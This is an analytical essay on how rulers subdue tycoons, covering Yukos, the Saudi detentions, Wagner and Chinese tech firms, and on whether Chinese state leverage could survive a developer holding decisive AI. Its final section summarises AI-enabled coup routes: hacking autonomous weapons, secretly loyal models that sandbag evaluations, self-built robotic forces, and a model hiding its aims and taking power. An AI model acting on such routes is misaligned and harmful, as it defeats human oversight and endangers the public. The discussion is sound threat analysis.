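Russia fought the US$50 billion award for eleven years. A Dutch district court annulled it in 2016, ruling that Russia had not been bound to arbitrate (Bird & Bird, *Yukos the saga continues*). An appeal court reinstated it in 2020. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last objection on 17 October 2025, when the debt exceeded US$65 billion with interest (OSW, *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’*, 2025).

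The shareholders then had to find property they could seize. By March 2026 they had collected about US$1.9 million, mostly from the sale of vodka trademarks, according to The Moscow Times. That is about three cents for every US$1,000 owed. London's High Court ruled that month that they could pursue Russian state assets in Britain, and Russia appealed. Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit* reported that the Court of Appeal made Russia deposit nearly £1 million as security because of a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost. In October 2026 two of the shareholders were asking Belgian courts for access to Russian assets at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels, according to ПРАЙМ's *Экс-акционеры ЮКОСа требуют российские активы в Euroclear* (2026). Most of the Russian money frozen there is central bank reserves, which have special legal protection.

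Foreign courts did little to deter the Kremlin. They could not return Yukos or free its owner, and two decades later Russia had paid almost nothing.

### What other Russian tycoons learned

Putin had already driven two media owners, Vladimir Gusinsky and Boris Berezovsky, into exile in 2000. Other tycoons understood that they could keep their companies if they stayed out of politics. Khodorkovsky's arrest showed them what would happen if they did not. The main business lobby asked Putin to explain the arrest, but he said there would be no bargaining over the work of law enforcement. The lobby did not press him further.

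In 2005 Roman Abramovich sold his oil company, Sibneft, to Gazprom for US$13 billion. Two years later the aluminium magnate Oleg Deripaska told the Financial Times that he would give up his company if the state asked for it. The liberal politician Boris Nemtsov told Kravtsova that the Yukos case had made it dangerous to fund the opposition, which was still short of money ten years later. Meduza's *Partisans should work with whoever they want* (2025) found that some rich Russians still help the opposition. But a few discreet donors are a much smaller threat than an oil magnate campaigning in person.

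The Yukos case also harmed Russia. The company's former finance chief said that investors cited it for years as a reason for caution and that money left the country.

### The Ritz-Carlton detentions

On 4 November 2017 King Salman of Saudi Arabia created an anti-corruption committee under his son, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, and the arrests began the same night. Detainees included Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, the country's best-known investor, Bakr bin Laden, who chaired its largest construction group, and Waleed al-Ibrahim, who controlled the broadcaster MBC. The authorities held many of them in the Ritz-Carlton and negotiated settlements with them individually. They announced no charges and kept the terms secret.

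The royal court declared the campaign over in January 2019. It said the committee had summoned 381 people, some of them as witnesses. Of these, 87 confessed and settled, eight refused to settle, and prosecutors would not settle with another 56 because of other criminal charges. The other 230 were presumably witnesses or people the committee cleared. The court said the state had recovered more than 400 billion riyals (about US$107 billion) in property, companies, cash and other assets.

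The total is hard to believe. The 87 people would have had to hand over an average of more than US$1.2 billion each, while the ten Saudis on Forbes' 2017 list of billionaires had about US$42 billion between them. Forbes leaves out much royal wealth, so the comparison does not rule out the figure. But the crown prince told Bloomberg in October 2018 that the state had collected a little over US$35 billion, less than half of it in cash. The government has published no list of what it received, and the 400 billion riyals may include land and shares valued generously, or promises of later payment.

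The New York Times reported in March 2018 that at least 17 detainees had needed hospital treatment for physical abuse and that one, an aide to a prince, had died in custody. Saudi officials denied any mistreatment. Even without violence, people who cannot leave a building until they sign are not negotiating freely, so their confessions are weak evidence of who was corrupt.

The campaign also removed a military rival. Prince Miteb bin Abdullah commanded the National Guard, a force separate from the regular army, until the king dismissed him on the night of the arrests. The crown prince already controlled the other security forces, so the dismissal left no detainee with troops to call on. Miteb reportedly paid more than US$1 billion for his release.

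### Anbang and Xiao Jianhua

The two Chinese financiers were Wu Xiaohui and Xiao Jianhua. Wu built Anbang from a small car insurer into a group that bought the Waldorf Astoria hotel in New York for nearly US$2 billion. He had married a granddaughter of Deng Xiaoping, China's leader in the 1980s. Police detained him in June 2017. The insurance regulator took control of Anbang in February 2018, and an industry rescue fund soon put 60.8 billion yuan into it. In May a Shanghai court sentenced Wu to 18 years in prison for fraud and embezzlement and confiscated 10.5 billion yuan of his property. The state later moved the sound parts of the business to a new insurer, Dajia.

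Xiao managed money for politically connected families through a network of companies called Tomorrow Group. He lived in a Hong Kong hotel with a team of bodyguards and held a Canadian passport. In January 2017 unidentified men took him from the hotel to the mainland, although mainland police had no authority to make arrests in Hong Kong. Regulators seized nine of the group's financial companies in 2020. In August 2022 a court sentenced him to 13 years in prison and fined Tomorrow 55 billion yuan.

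Officials had real financial reasons to act. Anbang had paid for long-term foreign purchases with short-term, high-yield policies, and a bank in Xiao's network had collapsed. Yet some familiar kinds of protection did little to protect either man. Wu had a tie to the most famous family in Chinese politics, while Xiao had foreign citizenship, powerful clients and a home outside the mainland's legal system.

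### When tycoons won, or nearly did

In 1996 Boris Berezovsky told the Financial Times that he and six other bankers controlled half of Russia's economy. He was probably exaggerating, but the bankers did have influence. President Boris Yeltsin was unpopular, his government could not collect enough tax to pay wages, and a Communist was leading the polls. The bankers put aside their quarrels and paid for Yeltsin's re-election campaign, and their television channels supported him. Afterwards one of them, Vladimir Potanin, became deputy prime minister, and Berezovsky received a post on Russia's Security Council.

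Bidzina Ivanishvili made his fortune in Russian banking and metals and returned to Georgia, where his US$6.4 billion equalled roughly 40% of the country's annual output. When he entered politics in October 2011, Mikheil Saakashvili's government took away his Georgian citizenship, and courts later fined him tens of millions of dollars over party funding. But most of his wealth was abroad, so the government could not ruin him. His coalition won the election of October 2012, and Saakashvili accepted the result. Ivanishvili served as prime minister for about a year, and many Georgians still consider him the country's real ruler.

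Yevgeny Prigozhin came closest to defeating a state by force. He was a caterer with Kremlin contracts who also ran Wagner, a private army that fought for Russia in Ukraine. Putin later said that the state had paid Wagner's fighters about 86 billion roubles in a year, and the army had supplied tanks and artillery. In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered Wagner's men to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's independence. On 24 June they occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don without a fight, and a column drove towards Moscow and shot down several military aircraft. Few soldiers resisted or joined it. Prigozhin turned back that evening under a deal brokered by the president of Belarus. He died in a plane crash two months later.

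Political scientists study this danger as a problem between a ruler and a powerful subordinate. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* previews a model in which the ruler's right-hand man can try to replace him through a coup. Prigozhin said he wanted to remove the defence minister rather than Putin, but Putin faced the same difficulty, because becoming more capable made Wagner both more useful at the front and more dangerous at home.

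### Why tycoons back a ruler who can rob them

The best-known theory of these relations comes from two Russian economists, Guriev and Sonin (2007), in *Dictators and Oligarchs*. Their model has two tycoons and a ruler. Each tycoon can produce or can grab from the other, for instance by bribing judges. With invented numbers, one tycoon's income might look like this:

| | The other tycoon produces | The other tycoon grabs |
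|---|---|---|
| He produces | 10 | 2 |
| He grabs | 13 | 6 |

Each of the two earns more by grabbing, whatever the other does, so both grab and earn 6 each, although each would earn 10 if both produced. A ruler could stop the grabbing by protecting property. If protection costs 2, the total is 10 + 10 − 2 = 18, which is 6 more than the 12 they earn when both grab.

The tycoons choose between a weak ruler, whom either of them can remove alone, and a strong ruler, whom they can remove only together. If the weak ruler tries to protect property, each tycoon can depose him and grab 13 instead of earning 10. To prevent this, he would have to pay each of them 3 on top of the cost of 2, so he lets them grab. The strong ruler protects property, but he needs only one ally, so he can keep one tycoon satisfied and take everything from the other.

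If changing rulers costs nothing, the tycoons prefer the strong one when:

gain from protection > (ruler's bargaining power ÷ tycoons' bargaining power) × income when both grab

With a gain of 6 and an income of 6, this holds only if the tycoons have more than half of the bargaining power. If they have 40%, the right-hand side is 1.5 × 6 = 9, which is more than the gain. They then choose the weak ruler, even though everyone together would be richer under the strong one, because no ruler can credibly promise both to protect them from each other and to leave them alone himself.

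The choice is also hard to reverse. If there are two tycoons and one moves against a strong ruler, the other does better by taking a bribe and staying loyal. With more tycoons, the ruler can rob several and survive. If it takes five tycoons acting together to remove him, he can expropriate four.

Guriev and Sonin illustrate this with Russia. Most tycoons backed Putin's first presidential campaign because they had finished dividing up the state's assets and wanted someone to protect what they had. Of Berezovsky's seven bankers, one had lost his influence before Putin came to power, and by 2007 two others were in exile and another was in prison.

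The result depends on the strong assumptions that the tycoons cannot make binding agreements with each other, that the ruler has no reputation to protect, and that no outside court can hold him to his promises. The model also assumes that the ruler chooses his victim at random, whereas Putin went after the tycoon who had challenged him. The model is therefore better at explaining why the other tycoons stood by than whom a ruler attacks.

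It fits China only in part, since Chinese tycoons never chose the Party and could not remove it even if they all agreed. *Ruling Elites' Rotation and Asset Ownership* (Polishchuk and Syunyaev, 2014) describes a more hopeful mechanism, in which members of a ruling elite who own assets and expect to lose power have reason to protect property because they will later need that protection themselves. Xi has led China since 2012 and abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, so this incentive has probably weakened in China.

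### Four conditions for subordination

Rulers in these cases subdued tycoons when the security forces were loyal, the tycoons' assets could not move, the tycoons did not act together, and none of them had a private force:

| Case | Loyal forces | Assets within reach | Tycoons divided | No private force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1996 | Uncertain | Yes | No | Mostly | Bankers gained influence |
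| Russia, 2003 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The state took Yukos |
| Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Most of those accused settled |
| Georgia, 2012 | Yes | No | One main challenger | Yes | Challenger won the election |
| Russia, 2023 | Passive | Mostly | One challenger | No | Mutiny, then a deal |

These five famous cases cannot prove a rule, partly because the quiet deals made when a ruler decides that a tycoon is too strong to confront seldom become public. Georgia also differs from the others because its government could be voted out of office, and it was.

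China's security forces are under firmer political control than Russia's were in 1996. Xi chairs the Party commission that commands the army. He has dismissed many senior officers in recent years, which could mean either that his control is secure or that he doubts their loyalty. But there is no sign that any senior officer would side with a businessman.

Chinese technology firms differ most from Yukos in their assets. Yukos could not move its oil fields out of Siberia, and Ant's licences and customers were almost as fixed, but an AI company's engineers can leave the country and a copy of its model fits on a few disks. Ivanishvili's case shows that a challenger is much safer with his money abroad, and China's travel approvals and export controls make that kind of safety harder to achieve. Xiao's removal from Hong Kong suggests that officials may also reach people over whom they have no legal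 authority.

Chinese tycoons have acted together only on small matters, such as the wording of draft rules. Their companies compete fiercely, and some of Alibaba's competitors stood to gain from the case against it. The national federation of private businesses belongs to the Party's united front system, so it is a poor place to organise resistance. No large technology company publicly defended Ant in 2020, much as Russia's tycoons abandoned Khodorkovsky.

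China also has no equivalent of the Wagner Group. Its private security companies mainly supply guards, the law keeps guns out of most private hands, and the Party has not hired a businessman to fight a war. Prigozhin was dangerous because the Russian state had armed him and then needed him. No Chinese company is in that position, though an AI developer could be if the state came to depend as heavily on its models.

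## How much autonomy Chinese technology firms have

None of the Chinese technology companies described so far openly refused a direct order for long, but some persuaded officials to soften draft rules, withheld data for years, moved abroad or bought computing power outside the reach of Chinese customs. Some scholars think the Party-state has largely erased the distinction between state and private business, while others think companies bargain with officials who need them.

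### The Chinese cases compared

| Case | Main instrument | Time until conduct changed | Company's response | Cost to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2018 | App-store ban, closure of one app | Four months from the first summons, less than a day from the closure order | Apologised and hired reviewers | Almost none |
| Ant, 2020 | Halted share sale, then restructuring | One day for the sale, over two and a half years for the restructuring | Promised to "embrace" regulation | A prestigious listing and profits for state funds |
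| Alibaba, 2020–21 | Antitrust case | Under four months | Accepted the fine the same day | Fewer start-ups and investments in affected industries |
| Didi, 2021–22 | App-store ban, security review, fine | Left New York within a year | Listed against advice, then submitted | Hard to separate from the wider crackdown |
| Credit records, 2018–24 | Requests, then licensing | Over six years | Withheld data and bargained | Years without the largest collections of records |
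| ByteDance's golden share, 2021 | 1% stake with a board seat | About five years after regulators first planned such stakes | Sold at a nominal price | 2 million yuan |
| Nvidia chips, 2025–26 | Import review | No reported delay | Obeyed at home, bought computing power abroad | Slower progress for AI developers |
| Manus, 2026 | Order to undo a sale | Three and a half months | Had moved to Singapore, then left Meta | Founders may leave China earlier |
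| Model exports, 2026 | Registration | Six days | DeepSeek and MiniMax registered | Little so far |

Party committees are not in the table because no public record shows one in open dispute with its company.

Officials got results fastest when they did not need the company's help. An exchange can halt a share sale, and an app store can remove an app, without the company's consent. A credit bureau needs companies to keep sending it complete records, so Ant and Tencent could stall by withholding them and arguing over terms. Undoing the Manus sale took months because Meta had to give up a company it had already bought. Export registration was quick, but it required little of companies.

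Companies gained most by acting before an order was final. Baidu and others got the 2023 rule on AI training data softened while it was still a draft. Manus's founders moved to Singapore before being told not to. Once a rule was in force, companies sometimes obeyed it selectively. Toutiao hired editors but kept ranking items by what users were likely to click on. Chip buyers complied with the import limits but put processors in other countries.

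### Political survival and growth

Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, in *Party-state capitalism in China*, argue that "state capitalism" no longer describes the country well. Their argument has four steps:

1. The Party's political survival now comes before economic development.
2. The Party therefore uses its power to discipline private owners, as well as owning companies and intervening in markets.
3. Entrepreneurs, and foreign companies operating in China, have to follow the Party line.
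4. State and private interests fuse, and foreign governments come to see that fusion as a threat to their own security.

Companies' work, like their ownership, has become a mix of state and private. During the pandemic, Alipay and Tencent's WeChat ran the health codes that people had to show to enter shops and stations. Ant's Sesame Credit blacklisted people whom courts had convicted. This description fits large companies in sensitive fields best, since most small businesses remain private in the ordinary sense.

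If the Party puts its survival first, its leaders should accept slower growth rather than loosen their control over anything politically important. The tutoring rules and the halt of Ant's share sale fit this prediction. The events of 2022 and 2023 fit it less well, because officials eased off when the economy weakened. A defender of the theory could reply that unemployment and protests also threaten the Party, so easing off helped it survive. That may be true, but then almost any policy would fit the theory.

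A narrower, more testable prediction is that leaders will end campaigns against technology firms but keep the tools they use to control them. This would be wrong if the state sold its golden shares, closed the algorithm registry or stopped vetting chatbots before launch. There is no sign that it has done any of these.

Timing also limits the theory. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes 2017 to early 2020 as a period of ambitious AI goals, heavy spending and minimal regulation, but officials closed Neihan Duanzi and suspended Toutiao in the same period. Leaders seem to have prioritized control where news and public opinion were at stake, and growth in the rest of AI.

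ITIF (2021), an American technology think tank, asked why Beijing needed a wave of antitrust fines, data rules and limits on foreign listings if no Chinese company is truly private. This is a good objection to the view that Alibaba or ByteDance is a branch of the government. It is a weaker objection to Pearson and her co-authors, who write about disciplining private owners and so assume that those owners have aims of their own.

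### Whether ownership matters

*Beyond Ownership* (Milhaupt and Zheng 2015) argues that the state has less control over its own companies, and more control over private ones, than its shareholdings suggest.

In March 2010, the agency that oversees the central government's state-owned companies ordered 78 of them to leave the property business. Almost three years later, fewer than a quarter had done so, and many had expanded in property instead.

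Private companies often obeyed officials who had no clear legal power over them. In 2010 the NDRC called in cooking-oil producers three times and told them to freeze their prices for four months. They complied, although the law let the NDRC set prices for only a few products. In Shandong, a state steel group took 67% of its private competitor Rizhao Steel under a provincial plan. The owner had tried to prevent this by moving 30% of Rizhao's assets into a company listed in Hong Kong.

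Milhaupt and Zheng conclude that large companies, both state-owned and private, prosper by staying close to officials. In 95 of the 100 largest private companies, a founder or controlling owner was a current or former member of a political body, such as a legislature or an advisory conference. The carmaker Geely received US$141 million in subsidies in 2011, more than half of its net profit. Milhaupt and Zheng call this relationship "capture", a term they use broadly to cover both outright bribery and alliances in which a company and the government come to share goals.

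The charters that Lin and Milhaupt studied gave Party committees far more formal say in state firms than in private ones. Milhaupt and Zheng do not claim that ownership is irrelevant, but we would not expect such a large difference if ownership were a poor guide to how much say the Party has inside a firm.

Their evidence on obedience has held up better. The 78 state companies resisted a published order for longer than any private technology company in the table, except in the dispute over credit records. State managers may have felt safer, because the government was unlikely to ruin a company it owned.

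Capture also implies that well-connected companies should be hard to discipline. This fits Ant's early years, when Jack Ma reportedly lobbied successfully to avoid central bank regulation, but in 2020 Ant's well-connected shareholders could not save its listing. Milhaupt and Zheng wrote in 2015, when capture probably described relations with the big platforms better than it does now.

### Bargaining and local protection

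Other researchers pay more attention to what companies do after they receive an order. *Paradoxical infrastructuring*, a study of Chinese blockchain and AI, borrows the phrase "the art of being governed" from the historian Michael Szonyi, who used it for the ways people in imperial China adapted to the state's demands. Blockchain's supporters valued it because it could run without a central authority. According to the study, the authorities at different times promoted it, tamed it and reused it for their own purposes. The study rejects the usual account, in which they first welcomed blockchain and then suppressed it.

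The bargaining view holds that Chinese agencies and local governments have different goals, that government rules are often vague, and that the state depends on private companies for jobs and technology. On this view, a company can look for a friendly office, argue about what a rule means, or comply slowly. If this is right, disputes should usually end in compromise, and companies with local allies should do better than those without.

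Many disputes ended in compromise. Ant kept 35% of its credit bureau, and the October 2026 draft on AI exports was milder than the options officials had reportedly discussed that summer. But there was little sign of bargaining over the main decision once the top leadership had made it. Ant could not negotiate its listing back, and the tutoring companies could not keep the right to profit from school subjects. Bargaining explains how companies influence draft rules and carry out final ones, but not the leadership's main decisions.

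The evidence that local governments protect firms is weak. Tencent wanted a state shareholder from Shenzhen but got one linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China. Authorities in Zhejiang helped DeepSeek by keeping headhunters away from its staff, but they also reportedly screened its investors. The threat to Rizhao Steel came from the provincial government, and some entrepreneurs in Guangdong had more to fear from police sent by other provinces than from Beijing.

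### State steering and managed pluralism

Recent writers on AI say the Chinese state controls the conditions in which companies operate more than the companies themselves. The Cairo Review called this "state steering" and compared it to building an exoskeleton around the industry. The state can build computing centres, buy AI services, set technical standards and draw companies into national projects without owning the companies.

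*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) starts from an official slogan: "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." The stage includes power stations, chips, trained engineers and data centres. Under a programme launched in 2022, for example, new data centres went up in western provinces with cheap land and electricity to process data from the crowded east. Companies then compete on this stage, and Yu calls the arrangement "managed pluralism".

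MERICS found a similar division of labour. The state gave its heaviest support to chipmaking, which needs enormous investment, and left software frameworks to the big technology companies. Developers of AI models got favourable conditions but less direct support.

A June 2026 article in the Cairo Review predicted that Beijing would tighten its other controls before seizing a laboratory. The prediction has held so far, as officials have since added export and travel controls but have not seized a laboratory. The article also listed the use of foreign data centres in ways Beijing found unacceptable as one condition that might provoke harsher action. Chinese companies have reportedly used foreign data centres on a large scale, and the government's known response has been to review more closely what crosses the border.

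The term "managed pluralism" would no longer fit if officials merged the leading developers or gave one of them nearly all the chips. So far, ByteDance and Tencent have received similar numbers of H200s, and MiniMax got export clearance alongside DeepSeek. But the image of a stage covers only the state's management of infrastructure and leaves out its controls on people, such as requiring some engineers to get permission to go on holiday.

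### DeepSeek as a hard case

DeepSeek does not fit any of these theories well. Its founder's hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for everything from its own balance sheet until 2026, according to Dina's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (2026). DeepSeek therefore became one of China's most important AI developers without a known state shareholder, and state support does not seem to explain its rise. It still had to follow the rules for public chatbots, but there is little evidence of closer supervision before its breakthrough in January 2025.

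The leadership honoured DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, while officials restricted some employees' travel. State investors later bought small stakes in the company. Party-state capitalism explains this attention better than it explains DeepSeek's earlier years, when officials may simply not have thought the company important.

Liang kept a great deal of freedom inside the company. He chose the investors and kept control of most of the votes. According to a source cited by Jiang, he told the investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips, but DeepSeek found Huawei's best chip inadequate for training.

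DeepSeek had much less freedom at the border, where it needed approval for imported chips and had to register before releasing models openly for use overseas. Registration was not burdensome, though. Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) quotes an account linked to state television as saying that AI companies could "continue with their commercialization efforts as usual".

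Angela Zhang warned in The Wire China that an American government with a stake in an AI laboratory might hesitate to act against it. The Chinese state's stake in DeepSeek did not prevent the CAC's reported investigation.

DeepSeek thus had wide autonomy over research and management, but little over chips, foreign releases and the movement of its staff. This is consistent with the state steering the company, but it doesn't test that idea severely, because Liang and the government both wanted better Chinese models. It would be a much harder test if Liang wanted to release a model that officials wanted to keep secret.

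### What obedience can prove

Control, shared interests and fear of punishment can all produce the same obedience. DeepSeek, for example, may have worked with Huawei to please officials or to get round the shortage of American chips.

An example with invented numbers shows why the cost of obeying matters. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be controlled, meaning that it would usually obey against its own interests, or free. Officials tell it to do something profitable. The company has a 95% chance of obeying in either case, so its obedience tells the observer nothing and the odds stay even. Then officials tell it to give up a valuable deal. A controlled company would obey 90% of the time and a free one 20% of the time. If the company obeys:

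probability that it is controlled = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82%

Cases in which a company's aims visibly differed from the state's reveal far more about its autonomy than years of smooth cooperation. Ant wanted to list its shares, Didi listed its own against advice, and Manus had already joined Meta, but the state prevailed in all three cases. Companies resisted for years in the dispute over credit records, so the state's control was weaker there, at least while the regulator was willing to negotiate.

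A lack of open disputes between technology companies and the government is not evidence of either freedom or control. If founders expect quick and heavy punishment, they will give way in private, so the quietest industry may be the most tightly controlled. But companies may also be quiet because they agree with the government.

If punishing one company deters others, companies that received no order should also give up things they value. Tencent and ByteDance did pull back from investing in other companies after the Alibaba case, though either may also have had commercial reasons. But Trip.com kept its exclusive hotel deals throughout the crackdown. Fear of punishment seems to have curbed the expansion of capital, which the Politburo had condemned by name, more than it curbed ordinary breaches of competition law.

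No Chinese AI laboratory has publicly refused a request from the army, though such a conflict would reveal the most about how much autonomy these companies have. Outsiders cannot tell whether the army has asked any laboratory for something the laboratory would want to refuse. The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories were deeply involved in the country's military industry.

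## Whether state leverage would survive decisive AI capability

ByteDance, Ant and Manus gave way because officials controlled things the companies could not do without, such as app stores, a stock exchange and licences. An AI developer might one day build a system that made these things unnecessary or could stop officials from withholding them. There is no public sign that any company has decisive AI capability, meaning AI strong enough to let its holder defeat or escape the state's coercion. Past disputes therefore cannot settle whether the Party-state's leverage would survive such a capability.

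### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that leverage could fail runs as follows:

1. Leverage works through what a firm or its owners need.
2. Decisive AI capability could replace those needs, or disable the people and systems that enforce the state's orders.
3. A firm could reach this capability before officials understood what it had.
4. The firm could then act before officials did.

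If all four premises hold, a founder who had obeyed for years could suddenly stop, and officials would have seen no warning in the founder's earlier behavior. The argument fails if any premise is false, though officials might still lose control in some other way.

The Chinese cases support the idea that the state has more leverage over a firm when the firm needs something from it. Ant could withhold loan records while it needed little from the central bank, and it gave way once it needed new licences. But the state can also imprison a firm's founder. An AI system that can write the founder's code and contracts still cannot prevent an arrest unless it controls weapons or can do enough damage to make officials hesitate.

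### What AI could replace

AI would replace engineers more easily than anything else a developer needs. If a model could do most of the research, a founder who wanted to leave China would need to get out only a few people and a copy of the model, so travel curbs on hundreds of employees would matter much less. The model might also earn money from customers abroad.

Physical inputs are harder to replace. Better software can get more work out of the chips a company already has, but new chips still come from a handful of factories. Data centres need land, cooling and a lot of electricity. A company that ran its model in a foreign data centre might end up depending on the US government instead of the Chinese one.

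The premise about needs is therefore only partly convincing for a company that stays in China. It becomes more convincing if AI can disable the state's means of coercion.

### Three routes to force

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how a small group could use AI to seize a country in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They considered AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and strategy, and argued that it could threaten autocracies as well as democracies. Three of their routes would be open to a private developer:

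- **Exclusive access.** A few people at the leading laboratory have far stronger AI than anyone else. They use it to hack the army's autonomous weapons, disabling some and taking over others.
- **Secret loyalties.** The developer trains a model that appears to serve its customers but follows hidden orders. Each generation of the model builds the same loyalty into the next, until the army adopts one.
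- **Self-built force.** AI systems design weapons and automated factories make them, so there are no human workers to report the project.

Hacking and secret loyalties would let a developer command military force only if the army had already put AI systems in control of real force. There is no sign that Chinese laboratories are deeply involved with the military, so a developer probably has little chance of planting a disloyal model in the army for now. Forethought also judged in 2025 that the deception researchers could train into models was still basic and easy to detect.

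A force that the company builds itself does not depend on what the army buys, but it is the hardest of the three to hide. The company would need robots that can do the work of people, as well as factories, materials and power, which local officials would see. It might present the factories as ordinary ones and convert them later. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters kept other troops from intervening, so the company would not have to defeat the whole Chinese army. But a software company with drones probably could not hope for officers to join it, as a general who starts a coup can.

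The founder might also fail to control the AI. A model that hid its own aims could help with a coup and later take power itself, leaving neither the founder nor the Party with any leverage.

### How much warning officials would have

Chinese officials test chatbots before companies launch them, but they learn little from this about a model that a company uses only internally. They have begun to consider the problem, since the commerce ministry's meetings in the summer of 2026 also covered unreleased models. Tests may not be enough, though. Forethought warns that a secretly loyal model could deliberately perform badly when outsiders evaluate it.

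Officials have other ways to find out how good a firm's newest model is. Hundreds of employees, some of them Party members, may know what it can do, and competitors try to hire them. A large training run also uses chips and electricity that officials can track. Officials would learn less from these sources if AI took over the research, because fewer people would know how good the newest model was.

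What matters is how long officials need compared with the developer. They keep control if:

time to understand + time to act < time the developer needs to become safe from coercion

Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials need 90 days to understand what a developer has and two more to act, while the developer needs a year to secure its own power supply and means of defence. Officials then have 273 days to spare. If AI cuts the developer's year to 60 days, officials are 32 days too late.

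Acting faster would hardly help in the second case. Officials can already act quickly, as they did when they stopped Ant's share sale, but they take longer to understand what firms are doing. Regulators took years to act against Alibaba's exclusive contracts, even though the merchants who signed them knew the terms.

Forethought expects AI to drastically shorten the time a developer needs to act. It estimates that an advanced system could do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day, and that one project could contribute more mental work to military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. That speed would help most with hacking, which needs little construction, whereas factories take time to build however good the design is. An attack on computer systems is therefore the most likely way for a developer to act before officials do.

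### An imagined developer at three levels

Suppose a private developer in Hangzhou has 300 engineers, two data centres in China and rented computing power in Malaysia. Its founder holds most of the shareholder votes. The table shows what four state measures would achieve as the company's model improved.

| Measure | Valuable model | Model the state depends on | Decisive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest the founder | Deputies obey and the work goes on | The founder submits, but the state may lose know-how | Works if the model still needs the founder's approval; otherwise may come too late |
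| Cut the power | Service stops and customers switch to competitors | Government services stop as well | Stops the copies in China but not those in Malaysia |
| Withhold new chips | The company gradually falls behind | Improvements that the state wants slow down | Too slow to matter |
| Put state engineers on site | They can watch the work and copy the model | They can run the current model but may not be able to build the next | Useful only if they arrive early and the model cannot deceive them |

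If a model is valuable but not decisive, its developer is in roughly DeepSeek's position. Other companies sell similar models, so officials would lose little by using any of these measures. They probably wouldn't need to, because the founder also knows how little they would lose.

If tax offices, hospitals and part of the army ran on one company's model, and the nearest competitor were two years behind, the state could still arrest the founder. But cutting the company's power would shut down the government's own services, and withholding chips would delay upgrades that ministries were waiting for. Officials could secure the current version by keeping a copy in a state data centre, though they would still depend on the company for the next one. Russia had a similar dependence on Prigozhin's private army.

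If a firm has a decisive model, when officials act matters more than which measure they choose. If they cut the power before the founder has used the model, and persuade Malaysia to do the same, they may win outright, because a copy of the model is useless without chips to run it. If the model has already broken into the electricity grid or the army's communications, the order to cut the power may never be carried out. If the model obeys only the founder, an arrest could also transfer the danger instead of ending it, because whoever holds the founder can try to force him or her to give the model orders.

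State engineers are most useful before the model becomes decisive, because they help officials understand it sooner. They also give officials a way to take the capability for themselves.

### When defiance would pay

A founder deciding whether to defy the state can compare what each choice is worth. On an invented scale, let obedience be worth 50, successful defiance 100 and failed defiance −100, since failure means prison and the loss of the company. If p is the chance of success:

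value of defiance = 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100

Defiance is worth more than obedience only if p is above 75%. The table also shows what happens if the prize for success doubles to 200. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Chance of success | Defiance, prize of 100 | Defiance, prize of 200 | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −90 | −85 | 50 |
| 50% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | 80 | 170 | 50 |

If defying the Party-state has only a 5% chance of success, doubling the reward does little to make it worthwhile. An ambitious founder and a timid one would both obey, so their obedience today is weak evidence of what either would do if the chance were 90%. Decisive AI capability would matter mainly by raising that chance.

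The more accomplices a plot needs, the less likely it is to stay secret. If it needs ten people, and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all ten do is about 60%. A founder who could replace them with AI systems would remove this risk, but the systems themselves might be unreliable.

Obedience is also worth less if the founder expects officials to seize the company anyway. If its value falls to −20, say, defiance becomes the better choice once p is above 40%. Threats of seizure could therefore provoke the defiance they were meant to prevent. Officials could promise to leave an obedient founder alone, but the founder would struggle to believe them, as investors did after the platform crackdown.

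The comparison leaves out loyalty, conscience and fear of starting a civil war, all of which would make defiance rarer. No public evidence suggests that any Chinese founder has considered such defiance.

### Dependence without rebellion

The state loses some control over a developer if officials can neither judge what it supplies nor replace it, even if the developer has no decisive capability and no wish to rebel. This is the more likely problem, because it could arise from ordinary state purchases.

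Suppose a ministry uses the Hangzhou developer's model to plan electricity supply. The developer says that the next version needs 50,000 more chips and that a cheaper version would be unsafe. No official can check either claim, and the ministry's other advisers use the same model. The ministry approves the chips. The developer has obeyed every order, but officials based those orders on information it supplied. Smaller banks were in a similar position when they relied on Ant's data to judge borrowers.

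A ministry's ability to replace a supplier matters as much as its judgement. It can credibly threaten to drop a supplier only if it can manage without that supplier until a substitute is ready. The threat is strong when a competitor is one month behind, but mostly bluff when the gap is two years.

China has some protection against this because several developers have models of similar quality and officials have spread chip approvals among them. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so the state can run the current versions without the company's help. But Forethought points out that if several suppliers all use one developer's AI to design their products, that developer could compromise every product at once. Chinese officials would therefore need to know whose AI each supplier had used.

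The state's dependence on a developer need not end in a crisis, and a founder might use it only to win better terms. But punishing the developer would hurt the state more, so the state would be less likely to do it, and the developer could gain the time it needed to go further.

### When the leverage works

If the state's leverage holds, officials may take the decisive AI capability for themselves. That would remove the founder as a rival but give the Party leadership a power that no Chinese government has had.

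Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. It argues that even dictators now need soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders. AI systems loyal to one person could do this work instead, and they would not refuse an illegal order or inform on the person who gave it, so a leader could do without even close allies.

In China, the rest of the Party elite would be among the losers. In Guriev and Sonin's model of tycoons and rulers, even a strong ruler has to keep at least one ally satisfied, but a leader with an obedient AI workforce might not need allies at all. Other Politburo members and senior army officers therefore have reason to worry about who would control an AI laboratory if the state seized it, and some might prefer to leave it in private hands or put several bodies in charge of it.

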